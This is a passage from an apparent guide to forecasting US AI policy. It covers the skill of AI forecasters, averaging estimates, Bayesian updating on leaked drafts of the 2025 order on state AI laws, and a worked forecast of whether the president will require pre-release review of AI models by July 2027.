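Some of AI forecasters' apparent skill comes from copying market prices. ForecastBench shows its competitors the market price on some questions, and *The copier line* calculated that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it. An AI forecast may therefore add little to the price for a policy question with a well-traded contract. For a question without one, the AI has no price to copy, and its results on market questions are no evidence of how well it will do.

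None of these contests publishes a separate score for policy decisions. Metaculus's spring questions covered politics, law and AI but also sport, space and business, and it reported results by question type. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and led by 3.47 on 21 numerical ones. Most policy questions have yes-or-no answers, so this is a slight reason for caution, though the samples are small.

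Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. One such question is how likely Commerce is to publish a rule if the president has approved it. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but still rated the systems below superforecasters. It is safer to ask an AI system for the overall probability that a rule will be published by a given date, and to compare the answer with an estimate built by hand from the probability of each step.

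The second weakness is that both people and machines have underestimated AI progress. Alexander's list of underestimates includes a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Such errors carry over into policy forecasts. The fight over the June 2026 order began after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a forecaster who did not expect a model like that would have seen no reason for an order. Forecasts of AI policy many months ahead should allow for a capability that nobody has predicted.

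The instructions Metaculus gives its own bots are also a good routine for a person. Before stating a probability, the bot must write down how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It must also give extra weight to the status quo.

### Choosing and averaging

When a question has plenty of public news coverage and a deadline within three months, the best use of an hour is usually to find a base rate and then ask several AI systems with access to current news. Role-play takes much more work, which is justified when officials with conflicting goals must agree on one text, the base rate is near 50%, and the answer is important enough to spend a week on. Structured analogies are suitable when someone has worked through similar cases. Former officials are most useful for checking the list of people involved and the route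 the decision will take, before anyone assigns a probability.

When two or more estimates exist, averaging them is safer than picking a favourite. The arithmetic guarantees part of the benefit:

Brier score of the average forecast = average of the separate Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose that for the Affiliates Rule question the base rate for renewals gives 78%, the AI systems forecast 90% and the role-plays give 67%. Only the first figure comes from real cases. The average is 78.3%. If Washington extends the suspension, the three forecasts score 0.048, 0.010 and 0.109, which average 0.056, while the combined forecast scores 0.047. If Washington does not, the combined forecast beats the average of the three by the same 0.009. It will often score worse than the best of the three, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

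Combining forecasts helps more when they disagree and each has some skill, but adding weak forecasters eventually hurts. In the summer contest, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. In spring, the best bot alone trailed by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten trailed by about 2, so three to five good systems are enough. Metaculus takes the median of yes-or-no forecasts, which protects the result when one system misreads the question.

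Some teams, including the Good Judgment Project, move an average forecast further from 50%, reasoning that each forecaster has information the others lack. One method multiplies the log-odds by a fixed number, so a multiplier of 1.5 turns an average of 75% into 84%. For a dispute inside an administration, most forecasters have read the same few stories by the same reporters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and it is better not to adjust the average.

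The same problem arises when an AI system has looked up a market price or a Metaculus forecast, because averaging its answer with that number counts the number twice. A forecaster can ask the system to ignore markets, then check its stated reasons for any mention of them. If it has used a price, its forecast and the price should share one weight. Forecasters who record and date each estimate before combining them can also score the sources separately once a few dozen decisions have resolved, and replace equal weights with weights based on each source's record.

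## Updating on leaks, drafts and staff changes

A forecaster who has settled on a probability has to decide how far to change it when a reporter obtains a draft or an official resigns. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not:

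new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the news is if the event will happen than if it will not. News with a ratio of 1 should not change the forecast, however dramatic it is. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

### The order against state AI laws

In 2025 large AI companies wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, which they called a patchwork. The Senate voted 99–1 against one such attempt that summer. On 18 November President Trump backed another attempt, this time in the annual defence bill. A forecaster that day might have given a 15% chance that he would sign an executive order against state AI laws by 31 December, because the White House seemed to prefer an act of Congress.

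The next day, a draft of such an order leaked. Suppose a full draft would have leaked by then in 40% of cases where Trump went on to sign and in 10% of cases where he did not. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the odds from 0.18 (0.15 ÷ 0.85) to 0.71 and the probability from 15% to 41%.

People tend to consider how likely a leak is if an order is about to be signed, and forget the 10%, the chance of a leak if it isn't. Drafts that are never signed also leak, sometimes because an opponent wants to block them. If they leaked as often as signed ones, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should have stayed at 15%.

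*Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2025) described the draft order on the day it leaked. Under the draft, the attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and Commerce would withhold some federal money from them. Politico's sources expected Trump to sign it as soon as Friday 21 November (SiliconANGLE, *Trump could sign executive order to preempt state AI laws*, 2025). That Friday, two sources told Reuters that the White House had put the order on hold (*White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws*, 2025).

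In early December, Republican leaders left the ban out of the defence bill. Three sources then said the order was "back in play", according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed it on 11 December, 20 days after the Friday Politico's sources had mentioned.

| Date (2025) | News | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an order by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Before the leak | – | 15% |
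| 19 November | A full draft leaks | 4 | 41% |
| 21 November | The White House pauses the order | 0.5 | 26% |
| 5 December | Congress drops the ban; sources say the order is back | 4 | 59% |

These ratios are guesses made with knowledge of the result, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence of forecasting skill. A forecaster who read the pause as a cancellation, with a ratio of 0.1, would have dropped to 7% on 21 November and recovered only to 22% on 5 December. That last forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.61, compared with 0.17 for the 59% forecast.

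Halving the forecast may even have been too much. Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*, a law firm note, relayed reports that the White House was holding the order back while Congress debated the ban. After a 99–1 vote, a forecaster could have put the chance that Congress would reject the ban at 80% and the chance that an order would then follow at 50%, which multiplies to 40%. On that reasoning, the pause should barely have changed the forecast. When officials suspend a plan, it helps to find out what they are waiting for and when it is due.

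### Who gains from a leak

Leaking is one of the manoeuvres that Morton Halperin described from his time at the Pentagon, and officials are seldom punished for it. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, eight of them under President Obama. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and convict. Pozen argued that senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. If they punished every unauthorised disclosure, readers would know that they had approved any anonymous story that went unpunished. He coined "pleaks" for the many disclosures that fall between a leak and a story planted with official approval.

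Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that the executive branch has been unable as well as unwilling to stop leaks, because of legal, technological and political constraints. If Pozen is right, an anonymous story often has some approval from above and hints at what senior officials want the public to believe. If Sagar is right, more of these stories come from people acting alone, and each one mainly shows what a single unhappy official thinks. On both accounts, the lack of punishment is no evidence that the president approved. Both scholars were writing about leaks of secrets. A draft order on state laws is not a military secret, so whoever leaked it had even less to fear.

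Officials leak for at least two reasons. Reason's article *Government by Leak* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on leaks that hurt rivals and leaks that serve as trial balloons. In a trial balloon, officials leak a proposal to see who objects before committing to it. A leak meant to hurt a rival suggests that the plan was advancing and that someone could not stop it from inside. After a trial balloon, the reaction over the next few days is better evidence than the leak of whether the plan will go ahead.

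Three questions help to sort one kind of story from another.

Asking which camp gains from a leak does not always identify the leaker. The November draft named the AI czar, David Sacks, in five of its six operative sections. Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025) reports that Washington lawyers noticed at once how much power he would get and how many agencies the draft left out. Within two days, Republican and Democratic members of Congress had attacked the plan and the White House had paused it, which suggests that an opponent of Sacks leaked the draft. But the leak came a day after Trump had endorsed the ban in the defence bill, and the threat of an order could have been meant to push Congress into acting. No public evidence settles which explanation is right. Either way, officials had written a serious draft, but the leak does not show that Trump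 had decided to sign it.

The parts of a story that both camps accept deserve the most weight, because people seldom volunteer facts that hurt their own side. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) reported a rivalry between Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). One source said Elon Musk appeared at a summit by video because of poor coordination, while another insisted that Musk's team had chosen video all along. Both sources agree that he did not attend in person, and that is the only safe conclusion.

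Official denials are weaker evidence than they seem. In November 2025 the White House said that talk of possible executive orders was speculation until it announced them. It gave Axios almost the same statement in May 2026 about the order on AI models. In each case, Trump signed an order within a month. If the press office issues this statement whether or not an order is coming, its likelihood ratio is about 1, and it should barely change a forecast.

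A leaked text shows that somebody has drafted a policy, which a report that "the White House is considering" one does not. The text's markings help show what stage it has reached. Macias (2025), in *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*, noted that the November draft was labeled "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", which officials put on unapproved working papers.

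### What changed between draft and signature

The leaked text was a much better guide to the order's content than to its date. All six of the draft's operative sections remained in the signed order. The comparison below uses *Rumored Trump EO*, a machine transcription of the draft that the newsletter Transformer published, and the signed text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

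| Part | Draft, 19 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy | Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence |
| Lawsuits | Against state AI laws | Against state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy |
| Broadband money | Withheld from states whose laws Commerce lists | The same, for laws that Commerce lists as "onerous" |
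| Proposed federal law | Overrides conflicting state laws | The same, but spares laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI |
| Sections that name Sacks's post | Five of six | Six of six |

The title probably changed late, because the link to the order in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a White House page, still contains the old title. The signed version also omits the draft's attack on California's AI safety law and its complaint about "fear-based regulatory capture". If an opponent leaked the draft to weaken Sacks, the leak failed, since the signed order gives him a role in one more section than the draft did.

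The new exemptions match the objections from Trump's own side. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, describes populist, pro-family and national-security camps that all distrusted the technology companies' influence, and the pro-family camp cared most about children. Sparing child-safety laws conceded little, because the exemption limits only the bill that Sacks was to draft, not the lawsuits. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Josh Hawley still objected after the signing. A forecaster who expects a pause to change a text can look for the smallest change that would address the loudest allies' objections.

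Some published comparisons are unreliable. Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* treats most of the exemptions as part of the draft, but the draft that Transformer published has none. The redline may be based on a later version, or it may be wrong. It is worth reading the draft and the final order before concluding who won.

The order on AI models followed a similar course. Trump called off its signing on 21 May 2026 and signed a version with a shorter review period 12 days later. In both disputes, a cancelled or paused signing meant a delay of under three weeks and a somewhat weaker document. The reported retreat on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 was even shorter, and the government imposed the licence requirement the same week.

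These cases come from memory, and plans that were revived are easier to remember than plans that were quietly dropped. After a reported cancellation, there is perhaps a 50% to 60% chance that a similar measure appears within two months, if its supporters keep their jobs and the problem that prompted it remains. A leaked draft is also evidence that officials are still fighting over it, because people who have won an argument inside government have little reason to give the text to a newspaper before the president signs it.

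### When reporters name a date

There seems to be no published count of how often "expected to sign" stories were followed by a signing. The available sample of AI-related executive orders is also small. The White House page lists eleven from January 2025 to June 2026, including a general revocation of Biden's orders and one on federal purchasing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's running list, *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, adds the September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence", for a total of twelve.

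Reporters are known to have named too early a signing date for two of the twelve orders, the one on state laws and the one on AI models. The president signed both within three weeks of the named date. With Laplace's correction, these results give a 25% chance of signing on the named day and a 75% chance in the following three weeks. These two cases were chosen because the date slipped, so they can't give a failure rate for all such stories, and accurate predictions of the other ten orders may have gone unnoticed. The percentages are a starting point only for orders that officials are openly fighting over.

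Scheduled events did better. Trump signed three AI orders at a summit on 23 July 2025, and Compton reported that he signed the "Super Intelligence" order after a White House summit with technology executives. The ceremony planned for 21 May 2026 is the exception. Two successes in three events give 60% after the correction, but the sample is again tiny.

In a news story, "as soon as Friday" gives the earliest possible date, but many readers take it as the expected one. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, wrote only that the administration "may" issue the order as early as that Friday. Politico's sources were not strictly wrong when the order did not come that day, but a forecaster who put 70% on Friday would have had a Brier score of 0.49.

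The pause also applied to only one draft. On 24 November, three days after the missed Friday, Trump signed a different AI order, launching an Energy Department programme to use AI in science. News that one order has stalled is weak evidence that others have stalled too.

### Five reports of one draft

By the end of that week in November, many outlets had reported on the same six-page draft. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* notes that The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already covered it. Bloomberg Government's *State AI Laws to Be Targeted in Trump Executive Order* (2025), Fox News, FedScoop and Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, also described a draft they had seen.

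Once Reuters has described the draft accurately, another outlet with the same draft would print much the same story whether or not Trump was going to sign, so the later reports mainly confirm that the document is real. A forecaster who treated five of these stories as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would get a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, and wrongly raise the 15% forecast to 99%.

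A formula that survey statisticians use for overlapping answers gives a rough correction:

effective number of reports = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of reports and *r* is their overlap, which ranges from 0 if their sources are separate to 1 if they share the same source. The forecaster raises the ratio for one report to the power of the effective number of reports.

| Overlap between the five reports | Effective number | Combined ratio | Forecast, starting from 15% |
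|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five separate sources) | 5 | 1,024 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 10 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 44% |
| 1 (one source) | 1 | 4 | 41% |

For five stories about one leaked draft, the overlap is probably 0.9 or more, so the four extra headlines should move a forecast by about three percentage points. Overlap is harder to judge when sources are anonymous, because two reporters may have spoken to the same official without knowing it. It is safer to assume a large overlap unless the stories contain different facts. Reuters' report of the pause did contain different facts, so it warranted a separate update.

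### Other signals, in order

News about people and schedules can be as useful as leaks. The ratios below apply to whether officials will publish a disputed measure within three months. They are judgements based on the cases in earlier chapters, since nobody has measured them.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Drafting moves to a department that wants the measure | 3 to 4 |
| An opponent whose signature is needed leaves | 2 to 3 |
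| A new model alarms an official who has a tool to use | About 2 |
| A court date or a vote in Congress approaches | 1 to 1.5 |
| A summit is scheduled | About 1 |
| Officials contradict each other in public | About 1 |

**A transfer of drafting** ranks highest because approved measures most often stall in a department that opposes them. Commerce issued the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips only after Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Such a transfer is hard to spot in time, though, because BIS didn't reveal who had written the rule until it published it. The new drafter also needs a way to get the text issued. One of Curi's sources described OSTP as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. Moving drafting there could help an executive order, which the president can issue alone, but would probably delay an export rule.

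**A departure** matters most when the person leaving had to sign. Otherwise it can mean very little. Sacks, for example, helped stop the May signing after he had left his White House post. For the White House departures of November 2026, forecasters need to check who still has influence with the president and whose successor now controls the paperwork. If the person who left was the measure's main supporter, the ratio falls below 1.

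**A model release** is one of the few events that can change what officials want. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising Politico, describes an administration that kept its hands off AI companies through 2025 and changed course abruptly when Anthropic and OpenAI produced much stronger models. Within a month of signing a voluntary scheme, it had restricted Anthropic's models by letter and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It is hard to predict from a release what form the response will take. Companies release models every few weeks and most releases lead to no new policy, so the ratio of 2 applies only once an official with power to act has said that he is worried.

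**Court dates and votes in Congress** mainly help predict when the White House will act. The outcome of the defence bill determined when it would return to the order on state AI laws. A hearing is less useful than a ruling, because judges may take months to decide, as the Supreme Court did on Trump's emergency tariffs.

**A summit** also affects the timing of a decision more than its outcome. In May 2026 an industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the result of Trump's meetings in Beijing before deciding anything on AI, and the White House then planned its signing ceremony for the following week. A summit with technology executives in Washington instead brings signing forward, because it gives the president a public occasion to sign.

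**Public contradictions** come last because they usually show only that officials disagree, which the forecast should already assume. They are more useful when rivals reject the same option, which should sharply lower its probability. When Kevin Hassett suggested approving AI models like drugs, Susie Wiles and Sacks, who belonged to different camps, both played the idea down, and the June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

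### Moving too far

After a dramatic story, people may be tempted to change a forecast by 30 points when the evidence justifies five. Forecasters can test themselves for this with a result that the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed. If someone updates correctly, the squares of all the changes in their forecast, from the first number *p* to the final 1 or 0, should on average add up to *p* × (1 − *p*). This is also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster expects at the start, and good updates gradually reduce that expected score, on average.

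The price of Polymarket's contract on Claude Fable 5 returning by 1 July 2026 went from 76 cents to 28, then to 65, and the contract finally paid a dollar. The squared changes are 0.23, 0.14 and 0.12, totaling 0.49. If the prices were well calibrated, the expected total was 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18. The higher total looks like overreaction, but one contract is weak evidence. A question that starts at 15% and ends in a yes will also nearly always exceed its expected total, so testing for overreaction requires totals from a few dozen separate decisions.

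If those totals come out far too high, the simplest correction is to take the square root of every likelihood ratio. The November 2025 leak would then have had a ratio of 2 and moved the forecast from 15% to 26%. If the totals come out too low, the forecaster has probably stayed too close to the base rate after news that should have moved the forecast further.

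## A worked forecast: will the United States require review of AI models before release?

As of 5 December 2026, no AI company has to pass a government review before releasing a model in the United States. The Commerce Department tests new models, but companies take part voluntarily. The forecast question is whether the president will order, before 1 July 2027, a review that at least one class of AI models must pass before public release. The methods in the earlier sections give a probability of about 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%.

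### The exact question

The answer is yes only if the president signs a document that stops developers from releasing some class of models until a federal review has cleared them. The president must sign it after 5 December 2026 and by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 30 June 2027. Because the question uses the word "pass", a renewal of the June 2026 order on AI models would not count. That order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The answer will be based on the text on the White House website, or on the *Federal Register* if the White House has not posted the text by 31 July.

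| What officials might do | Answer |
|---|---|
| Launch another voluntary scheme | No |
| Make tests compulsory but let companies release whatever the result | No |
| Require a review only for models that federal agencies buy | No |
| Block one company's model by a letter from Commerce | No |
| Sign an order telling an agency to write a licensing rule, even if the rule is unfinished on 30 June | Yes |
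| Sign a secret directive whose terms stay secret | No |

The Commerce letter is the hardest case. Axios described the June controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other developers, and for a company whose model is offline, it may not matter who signed the document. But Commerce withdrew those controls after 18 days, and a standing review would also apply to companies that had raised no concerns. A second forecast question can cover letters like this one.

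### Who is deciding in December 2026

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which will report to him and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence and AI czar, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

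The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The deadline is 12 February 2027. The task force has lost people since October, so its chances of making recommendations seem slightly worse than usual, at 35% by the deadline instead of 40%, and 75% by mid-March instead of 80%.

Little of the task force's work so far points towards compulsory review. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account relayed in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that preventing too much regulation is part of the task force's job. Its leaders did warn AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice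 of incidents. Michael is also building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks, but that system deals with problems after they happen.

Most members whose views are known prefer persuasion to mandatory rules. Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Kupor told Curi that fixed rules would have unintended consequences, and he has more faith in outside audits and reports to company boards. Bessent favours the voluntary reviews at Commerce, which have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Clayton's and Ferguson's positions on compulsory review are less clear.

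Who writes the first draft also matters. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". David Sacks, who helped stop the signing in May, joined that council when he left his White House post. The report may therefore start closer to his views than to Bessent's.

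Susie Wiles held these officials together until she resigned on 5 November, two days after Republicans lost control of Congress. Trump had said on 16 October that there was "zero chance" he would replace her. Pantazi and colleagues reported that she had often been the last person he consulted before major decisions. The Information called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" and described a "void" on AI and cyber policy after the staff changes. Formally, Clayton now coordinates AI policy, and Stephen Miller has taken Wiles's place in the reporting line. Miller is known for his hard line on immigration and the war with Iran, so a forecaster should treat his view of model review as unknown.

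Miller has also been removing Wiles's loyalists, according to a Politico report summarised in Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was due to run a working group with Clayton on the companies' voluntary safety pledge. He left in November, reportedly because Miller thought he lacked the credentials. Matishak notes that a permanent successor will need approval from the Senate, which Democrats control from January. Fewer experienced staff and an acting director make delay more likely.

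Trump's statements are mostly hostile to new rules. In September, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, he said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He then wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported. He calls the pledge AI executives signed later that month "morally binding", though it is voluntary.

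The same September post also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". A president who considers himself the safeguard might well stop the release of a particular model, but he has less reason to set up a standing review, which would constrain him as well as the companies.

### Base rate: 6%

The first presidential order devoted to AI dates from February 2019. No president since then has required companies to pass a review before releasing a model. President Biden's 2023 order came closest, but it did not make developers wait for approval.

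The 207 days from 5 December to 30 June fit into that period 13.8 times. Laplace's correction, explained in "Turning past cases into a base rate", gives (0 + 1) ÷ (13.8 + 2), or 6%.

Arguably, nobody had much reason to order a review until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Counting from then leaves only about 1.2 periods of 207 days, and the same formula gives 31%. That figure is hardly evidence, because it comes almost entirely from the two imaginary cases in the formula. Still, the models are more alarming than they were in 2019, which is some reason to raise the forecast. But Trump has faced the choice twice since April and settled for a voluntary arrangement both times, which is a reason to lower it. These considerations roughly cancel, which leaves the forecast at 6%.

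### Position estimate: 6%

The scale from "Estimating the outcome from positions, influence and stakes" runs from 0 for no federal role to 100 for mandatory licensing. A voluntary scheme is at 40, compulsory tests are at 70, and a review that models must pass is above 70. The influence and stake figures are guesses, as they were for the dispute in May, but this time the outcome is not yet known.

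| Camp | Position | Influence | Stake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, Kupor, Michael and Sacks | 20 | 90 | 70 | 6,300 |
| Miller | 40 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Bessent and Clayton | 45 | 90 | 60 | 5,400 |
| Pete Hegseth | 80 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |

The weighted average is 38 and the median is 40, so both methods point to another voluntary scheme. The median is Miller's position, the least certain entry in the table. His 40 is only a placeholder for someone with no strong view who would leave things as they are.

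The weighted average of 38 is 32 points short of compulsory tests. In the European tests of these forecasting models, the weighted average had a mean error of 22.5 points and a median error of 14. An exponential curve fits both figures fairly well and implies that about 24% of errors exceed 32 points. If half of those errors are in the direction of stricter policy, the chance of a review that AI models must pass is about 12%.

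That 12% assumes that the president decides something. Every European proposal in the data ended in a decision, but Trump may sign nothing on model testing before July. Only one of his twelve AI orders up to September 2026 was about testing models, but the task force should report in February or March. A 50% chance of a new presidential document on the subject seems reasonable, which lowers the 12% to 6%.

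### Which camp the president follows: 2%

Trump may adopt one camp's advice instead of the compromise that the average represents. The weights are a first estimate of how likely he is to follow each camp, and the second column adjusts them for each camp's access to him and for his statements. The weight for Vance's camp rises because the camp agrees with Trump, and the weight for Miller's rises because Miller sees Trump every day.

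| Camp | Share of the weights | Chance that Trump follows it | Chance that it advises a must-pass review | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, Kupor, Michael and Sacks | 41% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Bessent and Clayton | 35% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Miller | 13% | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Hegseth | 12% | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |

The products add up to 5.5%. Hegseth has only a 40% chance of advising such a review because export controls might give him what he wants. Bessent's 5% accounts for the chance that a frightening incident at a bank changes his mind.

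The chain formula from "From announcement to action" then combines the probabilities:

P(order by 30 June) = P(new decision on model testing) × P(must-pass review, given a decision) × P(signed and public in time, given approval)

That gives 0.5 × 0.055 × 0.8, or about 2%. The 0.8 is high because the president can sign an executive order himself, without waiting for a reluctant department. But companies would lobby hard in the final days, as they did in May against a much weaker order, so the estimate is no higher than 0.8.

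This estimate is probably a little low, because estimates built from a chain of steps tend to be low and because it depends on the assumption that the camps' advice would stay much the same in a crisis.

### Market price and average: 5%

The average includes no market price because the closest contract, Kalshi's, required a "mandatory" process. Under the weighting rule in "The record of prediction markets on policy questions", even a heavily traded contract with identical rules would get a weight of only 0.35 (0.7 × 1 × 0.5), because the deadline is almost seven months away. At that weight, a price of 8 cents would raise a 5% forecast to 6%.

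"Expert judgement, role-play and AI forecasters" explains why a plain average of several estimates is usually safer than choosing one. The base rate, the position estimate and the chain give 6%, 6% and 2%, which average about 5%. The position estimate and the chain share most of their guesses about officials, so together they are worth closer to one and a half independent estimates than two. The easiest useful addition would be the median answer of three to five AI systems that have read the current news but not these figures. Role-play could hardly change the forecast, because 5% is so far from 50%.

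The range is 2% to 10% because the chain gives 2%, and the estimate rises to 10% if Miller turns out to strongly support review.

### News that would change the forecast

The likelihood ratios below are judgements, used with Bayes' rule as in "Updating on leaks, drafts and staff changes". Each row starts from 5%.

| News | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trump says publicly that he will require approval before release | 6 | 24% |
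| A draft order with a must-pass review leaks | 4 | 17% |
| The task force recommends a must-pass review | 4 | 17% |
| Miller publicly backs compulsory review | 3 | 14% |
| A new model or incident alarms an official who has a tool to use | 2 | 10% |
| Commerce blocks another model by letter | 1 | 5% |
| The task force misses its February date | 0.8 | 4% |
| The task force recommends audits and voluntary tests only | 0.5 | 3% |

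Applying the first row brings the forecast close to the share of tariff threats that Trump has fully carried out, which is about a quarter. The rows overlap, so if a leaked draft is itself the recommendation, multiplying the ratios for both would count the same evidence twice.

A new letter from Commerce should barely change this forecast, though it would get more press coverage than anything else in the lower half of the table. It would show that officials are worried, but also that they have a faster tool than an executive order.

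A cancelled signing would not rule out a compulsory order either. Shortly after Trump called off the May ceremony, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #170* that the order was "likely cancelled entirely", apart from its work on critical infrastructure, but a weaker version followed within two weeks. If Trump postponed a compulsory order in the same way, the most likely result would be a voluntary one, so the forecast should fall, but not back to 5%.

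Without relevant news, the forecast should fall as the deadline approaches. A 5% chance spread evenly over the 207 days leaves about 2% for 1 April to 30 June.

### If one assumption is wrong

Each row below changes one assumption and repeats the calculation.

| Changed assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| A new presidential document on model testing is 90% likely, not 50% | 7% |
| Miller strongly favours a must-pass review | 10% |
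| The base rate is 31%, counted only from April 2026 | 13% |
| A letter from Commerce that blocks one model counts as a yes | About 33% |

In the third row, Miller's position moves to 90 and his stake to 60. Trump follows his advice 30% of the time, and that advice is to require a must-pass review 90% of the time. Even under these assumptions, the United States most likely will not require review of AI models before release.

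The last row comes from the question's wording, not from any view of the officials. Commerce sent one such letter in the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos. At a constant rate, that implies a 57% chance of another in the next seven months. But one event is a poor basis for a rate, and companies now submit their leading models for testing before release, which gives officials a quieter way to raise concerns, so 30% is a better estimate. Combining it with the 5% chance of a presidential order gives about 33%.

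A company planning a product launch should therefore care more about the 30% than about the 5%.

### A log for scoring

The log needs a row for each question, written before anyone knows the answer. The scores are Brier scores, explained in "Decisions that the law does not settle".

| Date | Question | Forecast | Score if no | Score if yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | Does the president order a must-pass review before 1 July 2027? | 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 | Open |
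| 5 December 2026 | Does he sign any new document on testing AI models before then? | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | Open |
| 5 December 2026 | Does Commerce block the release of a named model by letter before then? | 30% | 0.090 | 0.490 | Open |
| 5 December 2026 | Does the White House confirm by 12 February that the task force has delivered its recommendations? | 35% | 0.123 | 0.423 | Open |

When a forecast changes, the forecaster adds a row with the date, the news and the likelihood ratio, and leaves the old row unchanged. The final score is the average of the daily squared errors. For example, if the forecast is 5% for 70 days, a leak raises it to 17% for the remaining 137, and the answer is no, the score is (70 × 0.0025 + 137 × 0.0289) ÷ 207, or 0.02.

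The first row alone is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 0% will score slightly better if nothing happens. The second row checks the first step in the chain. If Trump signs a voluntary order in March, the question forecast at 5% will still be on course to resolve as no, but readers can check the log to see whether the forecaster expected any order.
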